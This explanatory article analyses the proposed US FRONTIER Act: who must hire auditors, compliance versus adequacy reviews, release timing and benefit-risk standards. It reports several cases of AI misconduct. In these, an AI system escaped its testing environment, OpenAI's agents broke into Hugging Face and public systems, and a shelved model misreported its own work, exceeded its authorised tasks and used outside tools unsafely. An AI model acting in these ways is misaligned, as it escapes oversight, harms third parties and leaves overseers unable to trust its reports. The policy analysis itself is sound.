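# A federal audit law for frontier AI: what it would require and how it could be enforced

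## What an audit law would do, and where Congress stands

A federal audit law for frontier AI would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to open their safety work to outside examiners. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to hire an auditor, though California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws and the largest companies have made voluntary promises.

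The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 computing operations. It addresses *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover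 defamation by a chatbot or discrimination by a hiring tool.

Duties under the bill grow with a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A *large frontier developer* must publish a *safety framework* (the bill's term is "frontier AI framework") explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must pay for an outside audit every year. A *very large frontier developer* must also retain a government-licensed verifier.

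### What an audit is

An auditor is an outsider who compares what an organisation does with a standard and signs a report on the result. People use the word "audit" loosely in AI policy, and distinguishing audits from model tests, company reports and licences makes much of the disagreement about these bills easier to follow.

In a model test, someone gives the system tasks, such as answering questions about culturing a pathogen or breaking into a simulated network, and records what it does. The results describe one model on one set of tasks. They don't show whether the company would have caught a problem by itself, or whether anyone there had the authority to hold back the release. An auditor can use test results as evidence, but will also read records and interview staff. News coverage tends to confuse audits with model tests. For example, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require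 independent audits of AI models* describes companies submitting their language models for audit, but the bill has an outside auditor examine the developer, including its governance, its monitoring of risks and its response to the risks it finds.

The bill would also require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, including the results of its own risk assessments and the extent to which it used outsiders. Knowingly making false statements in the report would be illegal. The developer would still choose the tests, interpret the results and write the report, so even an honest report could rest on poorly chosen tests.

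A licence is government permission to do something that is unlawful without it. The sponsors' account of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes no requirement that a model receive a favourable audit before release. The bill's licences go to the verifiers. Large developers have a milder duty to register, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. That statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a company with no safety programme could fill it in truthfully, although it would violate other parts of the bill.

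### Keeping a promise and making a good one

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework (a *compliance audit*) or whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer promised (an *adequacy assessment*).

Suppose a developer has a weak framework, which promises that before each release two employees will spend an afternoon asking the new model for help with a biological weapon and will file a note on what they find. The company does this every time. A compliance auditor reads the notes, interviews the two employees, checks the dates against the release calendar and correctly reports that the developer has complied with its framework. An adequacy assessor reads the same notes and considers whether the procedure is good enough. Two people in one afternoon presumably wouldn't find what a determined expert could find in a month,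 so the assessor reports a deficiency and recommends a better procedure.

Conversely, a company can publish an excellent framework and then ignore it under deadline pressure, and a reviewer who studied only the document would miss this. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the verifiers' job is to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate "when followed properly". The compliance audit checks whether the developer follows it.

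The bill includes both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. The annual compliance audit must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. An *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for the purpose, assesses adequacy on an ongoing basis and reports at least every six months. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, developed and promoted this model of licensed private verifiers.

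Because only the very large developers need an IVO, a smaller company could still make the weak promise in the example. The bill would partly address this by requiring a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. An afternoon's work by two employees might not meet those requirements, but how much protection they give depends on their details, which nobody has written yet.

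### From the June draft to the midterm elections

The White House asked Congress on 20 March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the first House text to include outside audits of frontier developers in a national framework. They released it as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the two describing the draft as "the start of a serious national conversation". It also cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government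 had done too little to regulate AI.

The draft ran to 269 pages and covered much more than catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards among the draft's subjects, alongside its rules for frontier models. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, the draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its audit rules were in one way more demanding than those of the July bill that followed. Under the draft, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed verifiers would have audited every large frontier developer for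 both compliance and adequacy. The July bill lets any competent third party with no financial tie to the developer do the compliance audit, and reserves licensed verifiers for the top tier.

A draft this broad would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments on the draft. In a congressional press release republished by Capitol Releases, they say they used the comments to narrow the displacement of state law and sharpen the provisions on auditing and reporting.

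Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Their statements in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) show their different views of the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it would apply only to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an incident that week in which an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, thought the bill was an imperfect first step and wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

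LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily to the Science Committee. In early September, the page listed no action after the day of introduction. Senators held separate talks that month on proposals that include letting the government block models. In the House, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 16 September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The next day, Obernolte told an industry conference that the process was "frustratingly slow". He said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the package's pieces might be recombined into a single bill for a floor vote in December.

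Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least a 259–173 margin in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate ordinarily takes 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 and 67 at full attendance. A Democratic audit bill would therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate, and many more in both chambers if President Trump vetoed it.

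Trahan still moved quickly. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her press release in Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place and widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The bill may therefore reach the new Congress with stronger provisions but without its leading Republican, whose absence would hurt its chances given the arithmetic above.

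Obernolte had hoped for a hearing, but Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account mentions none between the bill's introduction and Trahan's new summary. One may still have taken place. The sponsors had not published the revised bill's text by that date, so a December floor vote on it seemed very unlikely. H.R. 9925 lapses when the 119th Congress ends in early January, and a successor will have to be introduced under a new number. It is also unclear which committee would handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

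*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports what three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December expected from the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who has written a frontier AI bill in his state, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, did not expect a bill to be signed within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

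### What exists without a statute

Two voluntary arrangements from 2026 partly overlap with the audits in the FRONTIER Act. In one, federal agencies review new frontier models, and developers can decline to take part. President Trump established these reviews by executive order a few days before the June draft came out, ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act would instead require audits of the companies themselves, conducted by private reviewers.

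The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, comes closer to an audit regime. NDTV Profit reported that month that Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), listed its terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and said the president would name someone to oversee it. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is not legally binding, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor or withhold documents from it without breaking any law. A statute would give the auditor a right of access and penalize a company that refused it. The accord still matters politically, because six companies have now publicly accepted that an outsider should check their work, and they will find it harder to argue against the principle.

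### Who wants a mandate

OpenAI had separately accepted the principle of a mandate. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements, and at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington he supported the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments. CBS News described this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party review. These assessments are the more demanding kind, because assessors would judge whether a company's safety protocols are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. But a spokesperson stressed that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. The company can still oppose the provisions on enforcement or state law, which may well determine how useful the audits are.

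Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, has claimed that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support third-party auditing. This is mostly true of the advocates, though their support is conditional. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" but said in the same statement that it had flaws he would like to see fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and endorsed the July bill, according to a later Capitol Releases notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less supportive. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the bill would displace state safeguards and lacked any channel for whistleblowers.

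The administration has given little sign of wanting a mandate. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. President Trump maintains that his existing powers are enough, and a later Axios report has him saying in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it unfixable. The bill required published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which is less than the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers. But the administration has campaigned against state AI laws in general, so the letter is only weak evidence of what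 Trump would do with a federal bill.

CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. Schruers wants one national standard, and at the December panel he raised a practical objection to audits. He said lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, perhaps with help from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An opponent could use that demand to delay a law indefinitely, but the objection is fair because the bill leaves much of the answer to later regulation and to the verifiers, who would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence.

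## Which developers are covered, and when an audit must happen

The FRONTIER Act leaves its safety standards to later regulation, but it gives exact figures for who must hire an auditor.

### Counting operations

Each of the 10^26 operations in the definition of a frontier model is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. If 100,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach that total in about 29 days. Universities and most start-ups can't afford anything close to that much computing.

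Later rounds of training count towards the total, including fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets a reward for good results). For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning reaches the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither amount would reach it alone.

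The U.S. House text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. If the original developer's operations count towards the company's total, a start-up could become a frontier developer by training a large, freely available model for a few more days. It would be in the bottom tier, where the duties are light.

Operations used to run a finished model don't count toward the threshold, even though developers can often get better answers from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer.

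A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It doesn't have to release anything.

### Counting money

A frontier developer is *large* if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is *very large* if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The period moves forward on the first day of every month, so a growing company can enter a tier in any month.

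A company must meet both conditions to count as very large. One with $3 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending would count only as large, so it would need a compliance auditor but not an IVO.

The revenue can come from any business, and the figures of a company's affiliates also count. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. The exclusion is presumably a drafting error, since US securities rules cover both direct and indirect control, but a parent company might try to exploit it.

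Google and OpenAI would both be very large frontier developers and would need an IVO. Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising, and its AI spending is far above $10 billion. OpenAI's sales and its AI spending over three years are also well past the upper figures.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in 2024. They said at the time that they would release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the company's valuation as about $32 billion, as far as its author knew. But money from investors isn't revenue, so if SSI has had less than $50 million in revenue in three years, it falls outside both upper tiers however much it spends.

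SSI's computing totals don't appear to be public, so it may not be a frontier developer. If it is, it would have to report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of its model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours, and the government could issue an emergency order against it. It would also have to publish a transparency report whenever it deployed a new model. However, the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a laboratory that kept its models to itself would never owe this report. It would have no published safety framework, compliance auditor or IVO, and it wouldn't owe the regular summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the government. A company that plans to build a superintelligence in private would therefore be one of the least examined developers in the country.

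The sponsors have already lowered the revenue threshold for large developers, which was $500 million in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They could close the gap by dropping the revenue condition from the large tier, since the $1 billion spending condition already exempts universities and small companies. A model can escape its developer's control, or a thief can copy it, before the company has any customers. A revenue condition can miss those risks, even if revenue roughly tracks how many people use a company's products and so could misuse them.

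### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise any of these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold. If researchers halved the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a frontier model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched by one that takes 10^26 next year, which is already too few to qualify, and by one that takes 2.5 × 10^25 two years after that. The later models would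 be no less dangerous, but the Under Secretary could not bring them under the Act unless Congress changed the law.

One reason to allow the threshold to be raised is that, as chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models that are by then unremarkable, and auditing all of them would waste scarce expertise. But a higher threshold would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that do pose a risk, so no single number can exclude the unremarkable models and still cover the risky ones.

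The leading companies would probably stay in the upper tiers anyway, because they keep training bigger models, but the gap would matter for their smaller models. The safety framework and transparency report requirements apply to each frontier model. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. On a plain reading of the definition, the operations used to train the large model wouldn't count towards the small one's total. A very large developer could then release a distilled model below the threshold without a report, even if the model had most of the original's abilities.

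The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, starts with the same threshold of 10^26 operations but lets the Secretary of Energy propose a broader or narrower definition. The change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That requires the same votes and presidential signature as an ordinary law, so changing the definition this way is hardly easier than amending the statute.

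The other proposal comes from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. His July bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) has no computing threshold. It applies to any model that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. Gains in efficiency wouldn't make this definition obsolete, but it would be harder to apply in advance. A developer can calculate its computing total before training begins from the number of chips and the training time, but it can't be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has tested it. Companies would also argue about what "high levels" means. A better rule might keep the computing threshold and add a power to designate smaller models when tests show dangerous abilities.

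### When a change makes a model new

Because developers usually change a model after release, the bill requires a new transparency report for any *substantial modification*. It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, adding a feature, and releasing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy).

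This definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. A change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide that. The definition is also about deployment. A company that improves its model with another round of reinforcement learning and offers it through the same website at the same price has changed the model a great deal but the deployment hardly at all. The company might have to treat the result as a new model, but the bill doesn't specify when retraining produces one. The bill's definition of a frontier model also uses "substantial modification" in a different sense, to refer to additional training.

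The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria. These would need to address retraining, because developers could otherwise improve a model in many small steps, none of which triggers a report.

### One model, from training to release

The Act has no pre-deployment gate, which would bar a developer from releasing a model until a review was completed or passed. The calendar mostly determines when the Act's duties fall due. The table follows an imaginary model through a year, assuming that its developer is very large and that all the Act's duties are in force.

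| Date | What happens | What the Act requires | Lowest tier with this duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training begins | No notice about this model; the company needs a current registration | Large |
| 31 March | A quarter ends | Summary to the government of risks from internal use | Large |
| 31 March | The IVO's half-yearly report falls due | Adequacy assessment | Very large |
| 1 May | Training ends and staff start using the model | No filing; the company follows its own framework in deciding on internal use | Large |
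| 30 June | A quarter ends | The internal-use summary now includes this model | Large |
| 1 August | The company releases the model | Transparency report, no later than the same day | All frontier developers |
| 30 September | The IVO's next report falls due | Adequacy assessment that takes in the released model | Very large |
| 15 October | Customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model | New transparency report, no later than the same day | All frontier developers |
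| 1 December | The company must hire its compliance auditor for the year | Compliance audit | Large |

On this calendar, the next scheduled adequacy report arrives 60 days after the release, and the compliance auditor starts work after four months. The bill sets a date for hiring this auditor but not for finishing the audit, so the public might not see the result until well into the following year.

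The IVO must report at least every six months, and it decides whether the risks justify reporting more often. It can ask for access to the company's records, staff and systems while the model is in training. If it concludes that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplemental report to the company and the government within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial modification such as the one on 15 October.

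None of this lets the IVO hold back the release. If it tells the company and the Under Secretary on 20 July that the new model's safeguards are inadequate, the company has seven days to describe its planned response, but could still release the model on 1 August without fixing the problem. The company decides whether to release the model for any danger short of an *imminent* catastrophic risk. If the IVO decides that a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

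The Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that promised in its framework to wait for outside testers before each release would break the law if it didn't wait. But it could also change the framework, and it would have 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. It could delete the promise on 31 July, release the model on 1 August and publish its justification on 30 August. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks might prevent this, but the bill doesn't require them to.

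### Bills that act before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, including classified tests and attempts to break their safeguards. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, and developers that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

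*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the programme as a way to make developers submit information before they deploy. That is a fair description, and submitting information is nearly the only condition the bill places on deployment. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse permission. The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for the tests to finish. A developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could argue that it was free to release immediately. Officials might be able to delay a release by continuing to request documents, but that would be worse than an open decision with reasons.

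The bill has no revenue or spending conditions, so SSI would have the same duties as Google if it had started to train a model above the threshold. The bill is weaker on internal use, because its ban on deployment applies only to access "outside the custody of the developer". Developers would still have to supply information about a model above the threshold that they use only internally.

Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model for 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls this in effect "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The NSA would test the model and share guidance, which the developer could ignore. Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secure AI Act sets a definite waiting period, so companies would know how long the government can take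 and testers would be guaranteed some time with the model.

A stricter 2024 bill, now defunct, would have created a federal review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered putting the burden on the government instead. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed involving the federal courts when officials want to block a model they consider unsafe. They also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test products and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

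Support for earlier checks grew that month. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. The next day, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking for "more examination of models before they are deployed, both internally and externally" (letter published by ARI, 2026).

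### A gate or a continuous review

Requiring an audit before release could delay the release, which is the usual objection to it. A 21-day access period needn't add 21 days, because a company can give officials a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests. But officials would then examine a slightly different model from the one the public gets, and the wait could grow if they fell behind.

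There is little evidence on how a federal review would work in practice. The voluntary reviews under President Trump's executive order of 2 June can begin up to 30 days before a release. By early August the White House had reportedly prepared a framework for the tests but hadn't disclosed its contents or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

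Going without a regular review can also cause disruption. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Senator Warner's office (2026) says that officials cited an undisclosed security concern, which they later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). It says the officials and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. A test before release might have found the same flaw before any customers depended on the models, but it might also have missed it. Requiring a test also wouldn't stop officials from acting on something they learned later. The episode supports having a predictable procedure more than it supports any particular waiting period.

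Frequent updates are a harder problem for a gate than delay. If a company released a new version every week and each one needed 21 days of review, officials would always be reviewing three versions at once. Limiting review to major versions would give companies a reason to split one large change into several small ones. The review could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault, unless the law exempted such repairs. An IVO that works with a company all year can follow small changes as they come and concentrate on those that matter.

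Internal use is another reason for continuous review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a gate on public release wouldn't have applied. A gate on internal use would be hard to design, because developers run a model constantly while they train and test it, so internal use has no obvious start date. The FRONTIER Act expressly extends the IVO's work to risks from internal use. This is an advantage over the Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills, although only very large developers would have an IVO.

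Continuous review works badly when a mistake can't be undone. A company that finds a fault in a model it runs on its own computers can withdraw the model or add safeguards, but if it has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that no order can recall. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model is a substantial modification, so the company must produce a transparency report that day. The government can also order an extra assessment, but it would be finished too late for anyone to act on the result.

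Congress could require the IVO to report on a model before the developer first releases it, and again before the developer publishes its weights. This would not be a licensing system, because the developer would still decide whether to proceed. An IVO that already knew the company could probably review a model faster than an official seeing it for the first time. The requirement would still cause some delay and give private verifiers some power over a company's schedule, so the bill would need to set them a deadline. In return, the Secretary of Commerce would have a signed judgment of the model's safeguards while an emergency order could still prevent the weights from being released.

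## The safety standard an auditor applies

An auditor needs a standard for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. That standard could be the developer's own framework, a regulator's minimum requirements, a legal duty to take reasonable care, or a fixed limit on risk. The FRONTIER Act uses the first two and adds a test that weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks.

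### The developer's own standard

An auditor who applies the developer's framework can determine only whether the developer did what it promised. The Act requires a large developer to identify the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, but the developer chooses them.

King compares this kind of audit to a professor's quick check that an essay is complete and on topic, and an adequacy assessment to the harder work of judging its arguments. The audit is only quick if the company's promises are specific. An auditor can easily verify a promise to test every model for 200 hours, but checking a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" requires deciding what was appropriate, which is a question of adequacy. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less.

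OpenAI both set and applied the standard when it decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's own tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, although it was better than before at finishing complex tasks.

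Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety involved a trade-off. OpenAI decided for itself how much deception was too much and applied that limit to its own product. No federal law required an outsider to agree to the limit, and none would stop the company from setting a looser one for its next model.

The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch over safety, but weaker evidence that companies' own standards are good enough. OpenAI had other reasons to give up the launch, since it was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' break-ins that summer, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product. A harder test of a company's standards would be a model that customers loved and that had a dangerous ability most of them would never notice.

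### Standards from outside the company

A regulator could write a list of requirements for every developer, such as testing whether each model can help someone make biological weapons or keeping its weights on isolated computers. An auditor could then report which requirements a company met, and the public could compare companies. A developer couldn't pass the audit just by making few safety commitments. But it could meet every requirement and still have a dangerous model, because regulators write such lists with known risks in mind.

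The Senate negotiators discussed a more open-ended standard. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published on 11 September, describes a "duty of care" under which companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Reuters could not determine what would count as the "reasonable" steps that the Commerce Secretary might ask developers to prove they had taken.

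In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. An auditor could likewise compare the cost of each missing safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. If the safeguard would have cost less, the auditor could conclude that a careful company would have adopted it. Other companies' practices would be relevant but not decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for having no working radios, although radios weren't yet customary on tugs.

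An auditor would have to decide what is reasonable before any accident, whereas courts usually decide afterward, when they know what went wrong. Two honest auditors could easily disagree. Lawsuits might gradually make the standard clearer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers. But for the risks in the FRONTIER Act, court decisions would come only after a catastrophe.

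Under a limit on absolute risk, by contrast, an auditor can find a model too dangerous however useful it is. The best-known example is a safety goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986. Under that goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living near a plant already face from other accidents. The Commission uses the goal to guide its rules and doesn't write it into each plant's licence.

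Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and tests of a model's abilities are weak evidence of how likely someone is to misuse them. An auditor could still apply a risk limit by making cautious assumptions, but a developer would have good grounds to dispute a precise estimate.

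### Benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO assesses whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House text defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Trahan's revision could change the definition, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not released its full text.

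The most natural way to write the July test is as an inequality:

E(B) > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + pₙHₙ

E(B) is the expected benefit, which is the sum of each possible benefit's value multiplied by its probability. Each *p* is the probability that a particular catastrophe will happen despite the safeguards, and each *H* is the harm it would cause. The bill doesn't contain this formula, and an assessor could account for probability and magnitude differently, such as by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

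Here is an example in which all the figures are illustrative. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $20 billion a year, and that an assessor values each life at $10 million. The assessor identifies two possible catastrophes:

- A cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage has a 2% chance of happening in a year. The expected harm is $100 million.
- An engineered pathogen that kills 100,000 people has a 1% chance. The deaths count as $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion.

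The total expected harm of $10.1 billion is less than $20 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable, even though the model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to 100,000 deaths.

Suppose the expected benefit is ten times larger, at $200 billion. If nothing else changes, the model will pass if the chance of the pathogen catastrophe is below about 20%, compared with about 2% for the original model.

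The test also doesn't require cheap improvements once a model has passed. Suppose the developer of the original model could halve the chance of the pathogen catastrophe by installing a filter for $10 million a year. That would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, at $20,000 each. Because the model already passes, the developer could refuse to install the filter and still have acceptable mitigation. The bill's rules on the IVO's report fit this reading, because the corrective actions the report must include are those *necessary* to achieve acceptable mitigation.

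The table shows how the model without the filter would fare under each standard. The absolute limit used in the table, also illustrative, is a 0.1% chance each year of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people.

| Standard | Result without the filter | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Passes, unless the framework promised such a filter | The company kept its promises |
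| Regulator's minimum requirements | Passes, unless the rules require such a filter | The company did everything on the list |
| Reasonable care | Fails | The company refused to spend $10 million to prevent $5 billion in expected harm |
| Absolute limit | Fails, and would fail with the filter too | The risk is too high, whatever the benefit |
| FRONTIER Act | Passes | The benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks |

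The argument for counting benefits is that refusing to approve a model can also lead to deaths. An absolute limit might block a model that would greatly speed up vaccine development, even though the model would save far more people than it endangered. Such a limit would also apply equally to a medical breakthrough and a slightly better chatbot.

But adding everything together hides who gains and who loses. A surgical patient accepts a risk for their own benefit. With a frontier model, much of the benefit may go to the developer and its customers, while a pathogen could kill people who have never used the model. The bill doesn't define "benefits", so an assessor could count the developer's profits.

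Any benefit can count in the inequality, but a harm counts only if it comes from a single incident large enough to meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A model that helped commit a million small frauds could cause enormous losses without adding anything to the right-hand side.

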